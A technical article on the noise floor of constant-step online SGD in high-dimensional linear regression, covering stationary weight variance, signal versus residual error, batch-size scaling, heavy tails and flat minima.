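# Noise floors in online SGD on high-dimensional regression: how weight variance keeps the learned signal from the optimum

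## Regression on a data stream and the two parts of the error

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard way to fit a model's weights, its adjustable numbers, to data. Each step takes a small random batch of samples, computes how the error on that batch changes with each weight, and moves the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the error. The learning rate sets the size of the move. Online, or streaming, SGD uses each sample only once.

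With a fixed learning rate, the weights move toward their best values, then stop getting closer and wander. The noise floor is the excess error that remains however long such training runs and however much data it uses. People often accept it because a fixed rate is convenient. Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach (2018), in *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent*, point out that a fixed rate leaves only one number to choose, that the influence of the starting point dies out exponentially fast on well-behaved problems, and that being 0.1% away from the optimal prediction often does not matter. Large diffusion models, the kind behind many image generators, are still commonly trained this way, according to Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*. In high dimension the noise floor is easy to underestimate, because the error is spread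 across many weights that are each only slightly off.

### The regression problem

Linear regression is the simplest setting with a noise floor, and it allows exact calculation. A sample is a pair: an input x, which is a list of d numbers, and a target y, which is a single number. The model predicts y by the weighted sum ⟨w, x⟩ = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. The expected loss is half the mean squared error over the whole data distribution:

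L(w) = ½ E[(y − ⟨w, x⟩)²]

The weights w* that minimise L are the population optimum. They need not predict perfectly. *Convex Quadratics IV*, a set of lecture notes on streaming SGD, works with a convenient test case. The coordinates of x are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, the vector w* has length 1, and y = ⟨w*, x⟩ + η. Here η is the label noise, independent of x and with variance σ², and no choice of weights can predict it. The loss then becomes

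L(w) = ½σ² + ½‖w − w*‖².

The lowest reachable loss is ½σ². The excess loss above this is half the squared distance between w and w*, and the noise floor concerns only this excess.

One step of online SGD with batch size B draws B fresh samples and applies

w_new = w − (γ/d) · (1/B) · Σᵢ (⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

The learning rate is γ/d, where the step constant γ stays fixed as d grows. Dividing by d keeps the effect of a step about the same in any dimension. A typical input x has squared length close to d, so with B = 1 a step multiplies the model's error on the sample it has just used by 1 − γ‖x‖²/d, or roughly 1 − γ. At γ = 1, the step removes nearly all of that error. If the learning rate did not shrink with d, steps would overshoot by more and more as d grew.

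### A gradient that is zero only on average

At the optimum, the gradient of L is w* − w* = 0, so an algorithm that used this gradient would stay there. SGD uses the gradient of a batch instead. For a single sample at w = w*, this is (⟨w*, x⟩ − y)x = −ηx, which averages to zero because η is independent of x but is almost never zero on a particular sample. *Convex Quadratics IV* computes its expected squared length as dσ². A batch of B samples divides that by B (own calculation), which reduces the noise but does not remove it, so even weights that start exactly at w* leave it on the next step.

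Only part of the gradient noise has this effect. Dieuleveut and colleagues split the noise in least squares into a multiplicative part, (xxᵀ − E[xxᵀ])(w − w*), and an additive part, −ηx. The multiplicative part shrinks as the weights approach w*. The additive part does not depend on the weights, so it alone keeps them moving at w*. If σ² = 0, the additive part disappears, and in high dimension online SGD with any γ below 2 then converges to w* exactly. A noise floor in this model therefore requires both random sampling and targets that the weights cannot fit exactly.

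Starting from w*, a single-sample step moves the weights by an expected squared length of γ²σ²/d. Only a fraction 1/d of this lies along w*, and the rest is orthogonal to it (own calculation). With d = 1,000, 99.9% of the expected squared displacement is in directions that carry no signal.

### Signal and residual

This lopsidedness is the reason to track two numbers rather than one distance. Write the learned weights as w = m·w* + u, with u orthogonal to w*. The signal component m = ⟨w, w*⟩ equals 1 at the optimum. The residual weight variance r² = ‖u‖² is the squared length of everything orthogonal to the true direction. It is easy to mix up with σ², but σ² is a property of the targets and r² a property of the weights. By Pythagoras,

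excess loss = ½[(1 − m)² + r²].

The cosine alignment, m/√(m² + r²), measures how closely the learned weights point in the right direction. It equals 1 only when r² is zero and m is positive.

Suppose d = 101 and w* has a 1 in the first coordinate and zeros elsewhere. Training gets the first weight exactly right but leaves each of the other hundred at +0.05 or −0.05. These small errors add up to r² = 100 × 0.0025 = 0.25, which gives an excess loss of 0.125 and an alignment of 1/√1.25, about 0.894. All three values are the same with d = 10,001 and errors of 0.005 in the other 10,000 weights. The table compares this vector with three others (own calculation).

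| Weights | m | r² | Cosine alignment | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population optimum | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct signal plus residual variance | 1 | 0.25 | 0.894 | 0.125 |
| The same noisy vector, multiplied by 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.894 | 0.100 |
| Weak signal, no residual variance | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.020 |

Cosine alignment does not depend on length, so it gives the two noisy vectors the same score, and it gives a perfect score to weights whose signal is a fifth too small. Shrinking the noisy vector lowers its loss, and 0.8 is the best factor. When the signal and the residual variance can only be scaled together, a weaker signal can therefore give a lower loss. Online SGD on a linear model does not weaken the signal in this way, because the loss is the sum of a term in m and a term in r², so the gradient with respect to m does not depend on r². Nonlinear models do not generally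 have this separation.

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022) prove in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* that, under regularity conditions, a few suitable summary statistics follow a closed set of differential equations as d grows. This is why two numbers can replace the d weights here. If the learning rate falls faster than 1/d, the equations are those of noiseless gradient descent on the expected loss. At order 1/d, they also include a correction for noise. They call this the critical scaling, where "critical" refers to noise entering the limiting equations, not to a limit of stability.

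*Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks* (Rangriz, 2025) applies the theory to m and r² in single-index models, where the target is some function of ⟨w*, x⟩ plus noise. The correction appears in the equation for r² but not in the one for m. Because m is linear in the weights, zero-mean noise in the updates cancels on average, whereas r² is a square, so the noise adds to it regardless of sign. Noise can still affect m, but only through r².

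If the coordinates of x are correlated, with covariance matrix H, the excess loss becomes ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*), and m and r² no longer determine it. *Convex Quadratics IV* notes that no finite collection of polynomial statistics then gives closed equations, so an exact description needs the whole spectrum of H.

### Three meanings of "SGD does not converge"

Saying that weight variance "keeps the learned signal from the optimum" can mean that single iterates keep fluctuating, that their alignment with the true weights stays below 1, or that their average differs from the optimum. These claims require different conditions.

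Fluctuation requires only a fixed learning rate and gradient noise that does not vanish at the optimum, so it occurs in any dimension, including one. For smooth, strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped, with curvature bounded away from zero) and independent noise, Dieuleveut and colleagues prove that the influence of the starting point decays exponentially and the distribution of the weights approaches a unique stationary distribution. Individual iterates keep moving, at a typical distance from the optimum proportional to the square root of the learning rate.

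With a single weight, there is no orthogonal direction, so a positive weight has alignment 1 however much it fluctuates. With a few weights, a small enough learning rate brings the alignment as close to 1 as desired. But when d grows while γ stays fixed, small errors in the d − 1 orthogonal directions add up to an r² that does not shrink with time or with d, which keeps the alignment below 1.

In high dimensions, the weights keep fluctuating while the loss is nearly constant, so a flat loss curve is not evidence that the weights have stopped moving. *Convex Quadratics IV* includes simulations at γ = 1 with d = 50, 200 and 800. The median excess loss followed the same curve at all three dimensions, while the spread between runs narrowed roughly as 1/√d.

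Individual iterates can be wrong even when their average is right. For example, if the optimum is (1, 0), the iterates (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) each have alignment 0.894 with it, but their average is exactly right. In linear regression on independent samples, the average of the weights is also right in the long run. The expected gradient is a linear function of the weights, so its average over the iterates equals its value at the average weights. Once the distribution of the weights is stationary, this value is zero, which is only possible at w*. Dieuleveut and colleagues show that outside the quadratic case the mean of the stationary distribution generally misses the optimum, by an amount proportional to the learning rate when that rate is small. This gap is the stationary bias.

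Hu and colleagues give a one-dimensional example, f(x) = x²/2 + a(sin x − x) with a between 0 and 1. Its only minimum is at x = 0, but the slope near the minimum is gentler on the right than on the left. Symmetric noise therefore pushes the iterates further to the right, and their mean is strictly positive. One dimension has no orthogonal directions, so this is bias without misalignment. Correlated data streams can produce bias even in linear regression, because the current weights then contain information about the next sample. The distinction matters in practice because averaging past weights smooths out fluctuation and orthogonal error but leaves bias unchanged.

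### From shrinking steps to on-line learning

The oldest way to handle gradient noise is to shrink the learning rate over time. In *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, Robbins and Monro (1951) wanted to find the level x at which the expected response to an experiment equals a given value α, when each trial returns only a noisy response. One of their examples is sensitivity testing, where each trial shows only whether the subject responded at the chosen level. Their rule is xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + aₙ(α − yₙ), where yₙ is the observed response and the steps aₙ shrink like 1/n. They proved that the mean squared distance to the solution goes to zero, under restrictions that included bounded observations.

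When the response is a gradient and α is zero, the rule is SGD with a decaying learning rate. The step sizes must sum to infinity, so that a bad starting point cannot keep the search from reaching the optimum, and their squares must have a finite sum, which limits the accumulated noise. A constant learning rate violates the second condition, so the convergence guarantee does not cover it.

Widrow and Hoff kept the step size constant and measured how much error this added. Their 1960 Stanford report, *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, describes Adaline, a pattern classifier with sixteen toggle switches for inputs and seventeen adjustable gains. After each pattern, the operator changed every gain by the same amount to bring the error on that pattern to zero. Since each input is +1 or −1, this is exactly the SGD update above with d = 17 and γ = 1 (own calculation). The rule became known as the least-mean-squares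 (LMS) algorithm, and engineers later used it in adaptive filters.

Widrow and Hoff already separated fluctuation from bias. They wrote that, with a fresh pattern at every step, the mean gains converge on the best values while the actual gains make "random excursions" around them. They called the resulting loss of performance the misadjustment, defined as the mean increase in squared error divided by the minimum squared error. Using an approximation for small steps, they estimated a misadjustment of ½ for their full-correction rule, and they reported good agreement with simulations. However, the exact formula for Gaussian inputs in *Convex Quadratics IV* implies a misadjustment of 1 at the same step constant.

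They also analyzed training without a stream. If the machine cycles slowly through a fixed set of N patterns, the gains stop wandering and settle on the best values for those N patterns rather than for the population, which introduces a sampling error. In four trials, Adaline was trained on ten noisy patterns out of a hundred and then tested on all hundred. It made between 19 and 28 errors, against 12 for the best setting. The average misadjustment was 91.5%, compared with the 100% predicted by their theory.

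The dependence on dimension was explicit by the 1970s. Widrow, McCool and colleagues (1976), in *Stationary and Nonstationary Learning Characteristics of the LMS Adaptive Filter*, found that gradient estimation adds noise to the weights in proportion to both the speed of adaptation and the number of weights. They also gave a good reason to tolerate this noise when the optimum drifts, which is that lowering the learning rate increases the error from lag. The best fixed rate makes the error from noise equal to the error from lag.

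Physicists began studying the subject around 1990 with statistical mechanics. In their teacher–student setting, one fixed weight vector generates the targets and a second learns to reproduce them. Barkai, Seung and Sompolinsky describe on-line learning as a regime in which the learner receives a new example at each time step and neither stores nor reuses it. According to *Supervised learning with restricted training sets* (2001), about a decade of such work had produced results on convergence speed and optimal learning rates, but its most serious restriction was the assumption of unlimited data.

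The m and r² used here come from that tradition, whose terms vary. In *Ensemble learning of linear perceptron; Online learning theory*, "overlap" means the cosine alignment between teacher and student, with the student's length divided out, while Rangriz uses "correlation" for the undivided m. Rangriz credits the physicists Saad and Solla with introducing such order parameters for SGD in the 1990s, and Ben Arous and colleagues trace the noise correction at learning rates of order 1/d to the same teacher–student work.

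## How gradient noise produces a lasting weight variance

Gradient noise moves the weights at every step, and the slope of the loss pulls them back toward the minimum. With a fixed learning rate, the weight variance settles at the level where the pull removes as much variance per step as the noise adds. The case of a single weight is enough to show this level.

### One weight

Take the loss L(w) = ½h(w − w*)², where h > 0 is the curvature, and write e = w − w* for the error. SGD uses the slope he plus a noise term ξ with mean zero and variance s², drawn independently at each step. With learning rate η (in one dimension the same number as the step constant γ), one step gives

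e_new = e − η(he + ξ) = (1 − ηh)e − ηξ.

The old error shrinks by the factor 1 − ηh, and fresh noise comes in. The mean error therefore goes to zero. For the variance V, square both sides and average. The cross term drops out because the new noise is independent of the old error, which leaves

V_new = (1 − ηh)²V + η²s².

The variance stops changing when V_new = V. Since 1 − (1 − ηh)² = ηh(2 − ηh), this happens at

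V = ηs² / (h(2 − ηh)), for 0 < ηh < 2.

The excess loss is ½hV = ηs²/(2(2 − ηh)). If ηh exceeds 2, each step overshoots the optimum and ends farther from it than it started, so the variance grows without bound.

With h = s² = 1, a learning rate of η = 0.1 gives a variance of V = 0.0526 and a typical error of 0.23. At η = 0.01, the variance falls to 0.0050 and the typical error to 0.07, but the variance takes longer to settle. Starting from the optimum, it comes within 1% of its final value after about 22 steps at η = 0.1 and about 230 at η = 0.01 (own calculation).

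For small steps, V is close to ηs²/(2h), so the typical error scales with √η. Seo (2026) explains in *Sharp Stationary Gaussian Approximation for Constant-Stepsize SGD* that the weights retain roughly the last 1/η noise terms, each of size η. The variances of independent terms add, so the sum of these terms has size √(1/η) · η = √η.

Using a batch of B samples divides s² by B. At η = 0.1, raising B from 1 to 10 lowers V from 0.0526 to 0.00526. Lowering η to 0.01 would give almost the same variance, but the larger batch does not slow convergence per step, although each step uses ten times the data. For small steps, V therefore depends on η and B only through the ratio η/B. This rule fails for large steps because the factor 2 − ηh contains η but not B. With η = 1 and B = 10, V is 0.1, nearly twice its value at η = 0.1 and B = 1, even though η/B is the same (own calculation).

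### Several weights

With d weights, the curvature becomes a matrix H, which in linear regression is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Let C be the covariance matrix of the gradient noise and S that of the weights in the stationary distribution. The same argument gives a matrix balance equation:

HS + SH − ηHSH = ηC.

The left side of the equation is the variance that contraction removes in a step, and the right side is the variance that noise adds, both divided by η. Along each eigenvector of H, the equation reduces to the one-dimensional formula with that direction's h and s².

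Suppose two directions have curvatures 1 and 0.01, both with noise variance 1, and η = 0.1. Their weight variances are 0.053 and 5.0, but they add almost the same amount to the excess loss, 0.026 and 0.025 (own calculation). The weight wanders much further in the flat direction, where wandering costs little. This holds generally for small steps. Dropping the term ηHSH and taking the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) gives an excess loss of

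½ tr(HS) = η tr(C)/4.

The curvature cancels, leaving only the total noise. Every noisy direction contributes to the trace, so the noise floor depends on dimension. Li and Wu (2026), in *Moment-Accurate Gaussian Mixtures for Constant-Step Stochastic Approximation*, prove that the formula also holds near each minimum of a broad class of non-quadratic losses.

Flat directions also take longer to reach their final variance. In the example, the steep direction comes close to it in about 5 steps and the flat one in about 500. Neural networks have many directions that are even flatter. Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, started 1,000 runs from the same weights in a small network with 386 parameters. The variance levelled off in steep directions but was still growing in nearly flat ones when the measurement ended. Linear regression is a milder case because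 the noise covariance at the optimum is σ²H. The noise therefore shrinks with the curvature, and for small steps the final variance is close to ησ²/2 in every direction with h > 0.

The same group tested the formula on a language model with 6.6 million parameters, using 50 runs at each of three learning rates. In the 20 steepest directions, the final variance rose roughly in proportion to η. The small-step approximation was off by up to 25% at the highest learning rate, 0.010. Curvatures in these directions were around 50, so ηh was about 0.5 at that rate, and the factor 2 − ηh accounts for an error of that size (own calculation). The experiment is a weaker test of their prediction that the final variance does not depend on curvature, because the 20 curvatures only ranged from 46.5 to 55.8.

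Many analyses replace SGD with a continuous-time diffusion, which loses the term ηHSH and therefore the instability at ηh = 2. *Stochastic learning flow* (Schmid and Murray, 2026) derives continuous-time equations that keep both.

### Noise that grows with the error

The calculation so far has assumed that s² is constant. In linear regression this is true of the additive noise but not of the multiplicative noise, whose variance grows with the squared error. With one Gaussian input x of variance 1 and a target y = w*x + z, where z is label noise with variance σ², a single-sample step is

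e_new = (1 − ηx²)e + ηxz.

The contraction factor is now random. An input near zero leaves the error almost unchanged, and an input with ηx² > 2 makes it larger. Squaring and averaging, with E[x²] = 1 and E[x⁴] = 3, gives

V_new = (1 − 2η + 3η²)V + η²σ²,

so the stationary variance is

V = ησ² / (2 − 3η), for 0 < η < 2/3.

Li and Wu (2026) state the same result in *Gaussian Limits for SGD Without Stationary Moments*. Replacing the Gaussian x with one that is always +1 or −1 isolates the effect of the random inputs. Because x² is then constant, only the additive noise remains, and the variance is ησ²/(2 − η), which is finite for η below 2. The table shows the variance in both cases for σ² = 1 (own calculation).

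| Learning rate η | V with x = ±1 | V with Gaussian x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0050 | 0.0051 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.059 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 3.0 |
| 0.66 | 0.49 | 33 |
| 2/3 | 0.50 | infinite |

Multiplicative noise has little effect at small learning rates but dominates near the stability limit, because a larger error produces more noise, which increases the error further.

Ignashin and colleagues give the general one-dimensional formula for the weight variance, ηs²/(h(2 − ηh) − ηΓ), where Γ is the variance of the curvature from batch to batch. For a single Gaussian input, Γ = 2. Larger batches reduce Γ. With B samples per step, the weight variance is ησ²/(B(2 − η) − 2η), and the limit on η rises from 2/3 at B = 1 to 1.67 at B = 10 and approaches 2 for very large batches (own calculation). In Schmid and Murray's equations for general networks, fluctuations in curvature between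 batches also lower the stability threshold.

The weights can have infinite variance without diverging. At η = 1, the average of ln|1 − ηx²| is about −0.42, so errors still shrink in a typical run and the weights have a stationary distribution (own calculation). But rare large inputs cause errors so large that the average squared error is infinite.

For several Gaussian inputs with covariance H, Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*, derived the noise covariance, averaged over the stationary distribution:

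C = (1/B) · [(σ² + tr(HS))H + HSH].

The formula adds tr(HS), which is twice the excess loss, to σ². Errors in the other weights therefore affect each weight's updates like additional label noise. With many weights, this can matter even when each error is tiny.

### Streams and finite datasets

In a stream, every sample brings a new label error, so the additive noise persists. A finite dataset contains only N label errors, which SGD samples repeatedly. The weights then fluctuate around the minimizer of the training loss, which generally differs from w*, and under some conditions the fluctuations stop.

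Two small datasets show the difference between SGD noise that disappears and SGD noise that lasts. In both, the model has one weight and every input is x = 1. If the dataset has a single point with target w* + z, where z is label noise, SGD converges to w* + z and the SGD noise disappears. The population excess loss stays at ½z² because the weight has fitted the label noise. If the dataset has two points, with targets w* + 1 and w* − 1, the best weight is w*, but each sample moves the weight toward its own target, so the weight never settles.

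Ziyin and colleagues gave the general argument that no batch can move the weights when the training loss is zero. Because a sample's loss cannot be negative, zero training loss means that every sample's loss is at its minimum of zero, so every sample's gradient is also zero.

A linear model with d weights can generally fit up to d points exactly, whatever their labels. For N points, with N and d both large, the derivation gives an additive noise covariance of (σ²/B)(1 − d/N) times the input covariance when N > d, and zero otherwise. With twice as many points as weights, the additive noise is half that of a stream, and it approaches the stream's value as N grows. The derivation assumes that individual losses stay close to their average and that the weight variance is inversely proportional to the batch size. In a simulation with 1,000 weights, batches of 32 and a learning rate of 0.01, the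 weights did not fluctuate when N was below 1,000. Above 1,000, the fluctuations grew gradually with N and stayed close to the predicted curve.

Their experiments on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, tested other consequences of the theory. In a two-layer network with a learning rate of 0.5, the training loss began to fluctuate widely once the width reached about 200. Dividing the learning rate by the width kept the fluctuation roughly constant. They also trained a logistic regression classifier with a learning rate of 1.5 and varied the weight decay, a term that normally pulls weights toward zero. The best setting was negative, which they took as a sign that the large learning rate was already restraining the weights. Neither experiment tested whether the noise vanishes when a network fits every point.

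The weight variance also depends on the order of the samples. Training on a finite dataset usually proceeds in epochs, each of which uses every sample once. If the weights barely move during an epoch, the noise terms in it sum to almost zero, because the batch gradients average to the full gradient. Later batches therefore partly undo the push from an earlier one. Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, showed that this cancellation lowers the variance considerably in flat directions but makes little difference in steep ones, where the effect of a push decays well before the epoch ends.

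In a test on a small image classifier with about 137,000 parameters, the weight variance along the 5,000 steepest directions was roughly constant above a certain curvature and fell in proportion to the curvature below it. This makes the loss fluctuation in those directions an estimated 62% smaller than if the variance were the same in all of them. The reduction comes from a cancellation of noise in epoch-based training that doesn't occur in online SGD on independent samples, so variances measured in epoch-based training can understate those in online SGD.

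### The shape of the stationary distribution

The variance does not determine how often large errors occur. Writing out the one-dimensional recursion for constant noise gives

e = −η[ξ₁ + (1 − ηh)ξ₂ + (1 − ηh)²ξ₃ + …],

where ξ₁ is the most recent noise term, ξ₂ the one before it, and so on. When η is small, this is a sum of many small independent terms, so the central limit theorem makes it nearly Gaussian. When η is large, only a few terms count. Take h = 1 and noise that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. At η = 1 the weight takes only two values, w* + 1 and w* − 1. At η = ½ the error is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and at η = 0.01 it is very close to Gaussian (own calculation).

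Seo proves that the distribution of the error divided by √η approaches a Gaussian as η shrinks. The average distance one would have to move probability mass to make it Gaussian is at most a constant times √η, and an example shows that no better rate holds in general. The result covers smooth, strongly convex losses with bounded noise that does not depend on the weights. The noise may be correlated over time, in which case C in the balance equation also includes the correlations between steps. Linear regression with Gaussian inputs is not covered because its noise is unbounded and grows with the error. *Constant-Stepsize Stochastic Approximation* (2026) adds explicit error bounds for a finite number of steps and for tail probabilities.

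A nearly Gaussian shape does not guarantee the right variance. In *Moment-Accurate Gaussian Mixtures*, Li and Wu describe a variable that is standard Gaussian with probability 1 − 1/R² and equal to R otherwise. As R grows, the variable becomes practically indistinguishable from a standard Gaussian, yet its mean square approaches 2 instead of 1. The noise floor is a mean square, so rare excursions could double it without changing the typical weights.

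They rule this out for small steps in a fixed dimension, assuming that the samples are independent, the noise variance grows no faster than the squared gradient, and the loss pulls distant weights back. The loss must also have finitely many stationary points, none with a direction of zero curvature. If there are several minima, the stationary distribution is a mixture of Gaussians, each with its own covariance. How much time SGD spends near each minimum depends on the whole loss surface. In a simulated example with two stable points, the variances divided by η were 0.01336 and 0.01669, compared with predictions of 0.01333 and 0.01667.

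The evidence for networks is less complete. Schmid and Murray calculated how the weight covariance evolves in a deep linear network and in a nonlinear network that distinguishes two classes of MNIST digits. Their predictions matched the measured covariance in both, except where the weight distribution became strongly non-Gaussian.

#### Heavy tails

Multiplicative noise is one cause of such departures. In linear regression, each step multiplies the error by a random matrix and adds a random vector. Damek and Mentemeier (2024), in *Analysing heavy-tail properties of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use the theory of such recursions to study when the stationary distribution has heavy tails. With one Gaussian input x, the error grows when ηx² > 2, and several such inputs in a row can multiply it repeatedly. The probability of a run falls geometrically with its length while the error grows geometrically,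 so the probability of an error beyond r falls only like a power of r. About 4.6% of inputs enlarge the error at η = 0.5, but only about eight in a million do at η = 0.1 (own calculation). If the inputs are bounded and η is small enough that ηx² never exceeds 2, this amplification does not occur.

Ziyin and colleagues estimate that the lowest infinite moment for one weight has order 2B/(ηh) − B, so smaller steps and larger batches make the tails thinner. With B = h = 1, the estimate is 2 at η = 2/3, exactly where the variance diverges. Under the estimate, the fourth moment diverges at η = 0.4, while the exact value is about 0.38 (own calculation). At η = 0.1 the estimate is 19, and the heavy tail matters little in practice.

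Correlation between successive inputs can make the tails far heavier. In *Gaussian Limits for SGD Without Stationary Moments*, Li and Wu study standard Gaussian inputs, each of which repeats the previous one with probability ρ and is otherwise drawn independently. For any ρ strictly between 0 and 1 and any η below 2/3, the stationary error has no finite moments, not even a finite mean absolute error. This happens because an extreme input can persist for many steps and amplify the error at each one.

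For small η, the distribution is still close to a Gaussian with variance ησ²/2, as it is for independent inputs. If the label noise is Gaussian, the probability of any event differs from the Gaussian value by at most about 0.36η, or 3.6 percentage points at η = 0.1. A typical run therefore looks ordinary even though the expected loss is infinite. Averaging the loss over a finite number of simulated runs still gives a finite value, but that value depends heavily on whether an extreme episode occurred.

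#### Flat minima

The √η scaling requires positive curvature at the minimum. A loss such as |e|^m/m with m > 2 has zero curvature there, and its gradient, of size |e|^(m−1), is very small near the optimum. At a typical distance r from the optimum, the gradient reduces the squared error by about ηr^m per step, while noise adds about η². These two effects balance when r is of order η^(1/m). For m = 4, cutting the learning rate by a factor of 100 reduces the typical error by a factor of only about 3.2, compared with 10 for a quadratic loss.

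Zhang, Mao and Mukherjee (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima*, prove this scaling in several dimensions. They assume a convex loss that is equally flat in every direction, regularity conditions on the gradients and the noise, and, for m > 2, noise that does not vanish at the minimum. A separate result allows the flatness to differ between directions when the loss is a sum of one-dimensional terms. The limiting distribution is generally not Gaussian when m > 2. Their example is estimating a median where the data density falls to zero. For m = 4, the rescaled error z has a density proportional to exp(−2z⁴), which has a flatter top and thinner tails than a Gaussian.

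The excess loss still falls in proportion to η because it scales as r^m. In one dimension, the limiting distribution implies an excess loss of ηs²/(2m), which for m = 4 is half the value for a quadratic minimum (own calculation). At a flat minimum, the weights can therefore be far from the optimum even when the noise floor is low.

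## The size of the floor in high-dimensional linear regression

With Gaussian inputs, the noise floor of linear regression has an exact formula for every dimension, batch size and learning rate. As before, the inputs have d independent standard Gaussian coordinates, w* has length 1, the label noise z has variance σ², and e = w − w*. Let V now be the average of ‖e‖² in the stationary distribution, so that the excess loss at the floor is V/2.

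### The exact formula

One step with learning rate η turns the error e into e − ηg, where g is the gradient averaged over B samples. The mean of g is e. For a single sample, *Convex Quadratics IV* computes the mean squared length of the gradient as (d + 2)‖e‖² + dσ². The extra 2 comes from the input coordinate along e, which enters to the fourth power, and the fourth moment of a standard Gaussian is 3 rather than 1. Averaging over B samples divides the variance of the gradient around its mean by B, so

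E‖g‖² = ‖e‖² + [(d + 1)‖e‖² + dσ²]/B.

Expanding ‖e − ηg‖² and averaging gives

V_new = [1 − 2η + η²(d + B + 1)/B] · V + η²dσ²/B.

Setting V_new = V gives the stationary value (own calculation):

V = ηdσ² / (2B − η(d + B + 1)), for 0 < η < 2B/(d + B + 1).

With d = 1 this is the one-weight formula, including its stability limit of 2/3 at B = 1. The label noise appears only in the numerator, so it sets the height of the floor but does not affect stability. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum in large-batch training*, find that for general input covariances, additive noise likewise determines the floor, while multiplicative noise determines which learning rates are stable.

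*Statistical Guarantees for High-Dimensional Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Li, Schmidt-Hieber and colleagues, 2025) gives an explicit bound on the learning rate below which SGD on a strongly convex loss has a stationary distribution. For this regression problem with B = 1 and mean squared errors, the bound is 1/(d + 2), half the exact limit of 2/(d + 2). The paper's estimate of the stationary error has the same order as the formula, √(ηdσ²) (own calculation).

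### Why the learning rate must shrink with dimension

For small steps and B = 1, V is about ηdσ²/2. The factor d appears because a single label error z moves all d weights at once, by ηzx, and x has squared length close to d. Label noise therefore adds about η²dσ² to the squared error per step, while the pull toward the optimum removes a fraction 2η of that error in any dimension. V is approximately the ratio of η²dσ² to 2η, so it grows with d unless η falls.

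With η fixed, the floor rises with dimension and becomes infinite when d + 2 reaches 2/η, which is at d = 198 for η = 0.01. If η falls faster than 1/d, the floor vanishes in the limit, but training needs far more than d samples. For example, with d = 1,000 and σ² = 1, a learning rate of 1/d² = 10⁻⁶ gives V = 0.0005. The squared error then takes about 500,000 steps to shrink by a factor of e, compared with about 1,000 steps at η = 1/d (own calculation).

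At η = γ/d, the floor and the number of samples per dimension both stay finite. The formula becomes

V = γσ² / (2 − γ(d + 2)/d) → γσ²/(2 − γ) as d → ∞.

The limiting formula is a good approximation in moderate dimension as long as γ is not close to 2. At d = 50 and γ = 1, the exact V is only 4% higher. At γ = 1.9, the formula gives 19σ², but the exact value is 79σ², because at d = 50 the variance becomes infinite at γ = 1.92 rather than 2 (own calculation).

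### Batch size

For d = 1,000, σ² = 1 and η = 0.001, γ = 1, and the floor is V = 1.00 with one sample per step (B = 1) and 0.053 with ten (B = 10). The tenfold larger batch lowers the floor by a factor of 19 rather than 10, because errors in the weights double the effective label noise at B = 1 but add only about 5% at B = 10.

To train faster, a user can instead raise the learning rate along with the batch size. The table compares the two choices (own calculation). The last column gives the number of steps it takes for the gap between the expected squared error and its stationary value to shrink by a factor of e when the learning rate is 0.001·B.

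| Batch size B | V at η = 0.001 | V at η = 0.001·B | Steps at η = 0.001·B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1,002 |
| 10 | 0.053 | 1.01 | 101 |
| 100 | 0.0050 | 1.11 | 10.6 |
| 500 | 0.0010 | 2.00 | 3.5 |
| 900 | 0.00056 | 10.1 | 10.7 |
| 999 | 0.00050 | infinite | never |

Up to a batch size B of about 100, raising B and the learning rate η by the same factor leaves the floor almost unchanged and reduces the number of steps in proportion. As B approaches d, the floor rises steeply, and at B = 900 the error takes as many steps to decay as at B = 100. The scaling fails because η is then close to 1, so the updates overshoot along the mean gradient, which averaging over a larger batch doesn't prevent because it only reduces gradient noise.

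The batch size at which the floor diverges depends on how large the original learning rate was. If η = γB/d, the floor stays finite only while B is below about d(2/γ − 1), which is d at γ = 1 and 19d at γ = 0.1 (own calculation). A run that starts well below the stability limit can therefore use much larger batches.

At a given batch size, SGD converges fastest with η = B/(d + B + 1), which gives V = dσ²/(d + B + 1). With B = 1 this is σ²d/(d + 2), which *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions* (2026) also gives for the settings where SGD needs the fewest samples. For any B much smaller than d, the floor at this learning rate is close to σ², so a larger batch lowers the floor only if the user accepts slower convergence than that batch size allows.

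### A correct mean and misaligned iterates

The average of the weights approaches w*, as in any linear regression on independent samples. The stationary distribution has no preferred direction, because rotating the inputs leaves the problem unchanged. Each weight error therefore has the same variance, V/d. The signal component m has mean 1 and variance V/d, while the residual variance r² collects the other d − 1 shares. As d grows, m becomes exactly 1 and r² takes the entire floor:

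m → 1, r² → γσ²/(2 − γ), cosine alignment → 1/√(1 + r²).

At d = 1,000, γ = 1 and σ² = 1, the standard deviation of m is 0.03, but r² is about 1 and the alignment is about 0.71. The learned weights are therefore about 45 degrees from the true ones at almost every step, although their long-run average points in exactly the right direction. The alignment between two runs on separate data would be about 0.5, since their residual parts are nearly orthogonal (own calculation).

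At these settings the trained model has an excess loss of 0.5. A model that always predicts zero has the same excess loss, ½‖w*‖² = 0.5, even though the trained weights contain the full signal. Halving every weight would reduce the excess loss to 0.25, and averaging past weights would remove most of the rest.

### The limiting loss curve

So far the calculation concerns the end of training. The same one-step calculation also gives the path there. *Convex Quadratics IV* measures time as t = (number of steps)/d, so one unit of time uses d samples. For large d, the loss ψ(t) then follows

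dψ/dt = −2γ(ψ − ½σ²) + γ²ψ.

The first term is the progress that gradient descent without noise would make. The second is the loss that gradient noise adds, and it is proportional to the whole loss, including the part due to label noise. The solution is

ψ(t) = σ²/(2 − γ) + [ψ(0) − σ²/(2 − γ)] · e^(−γ(2−γ)t).

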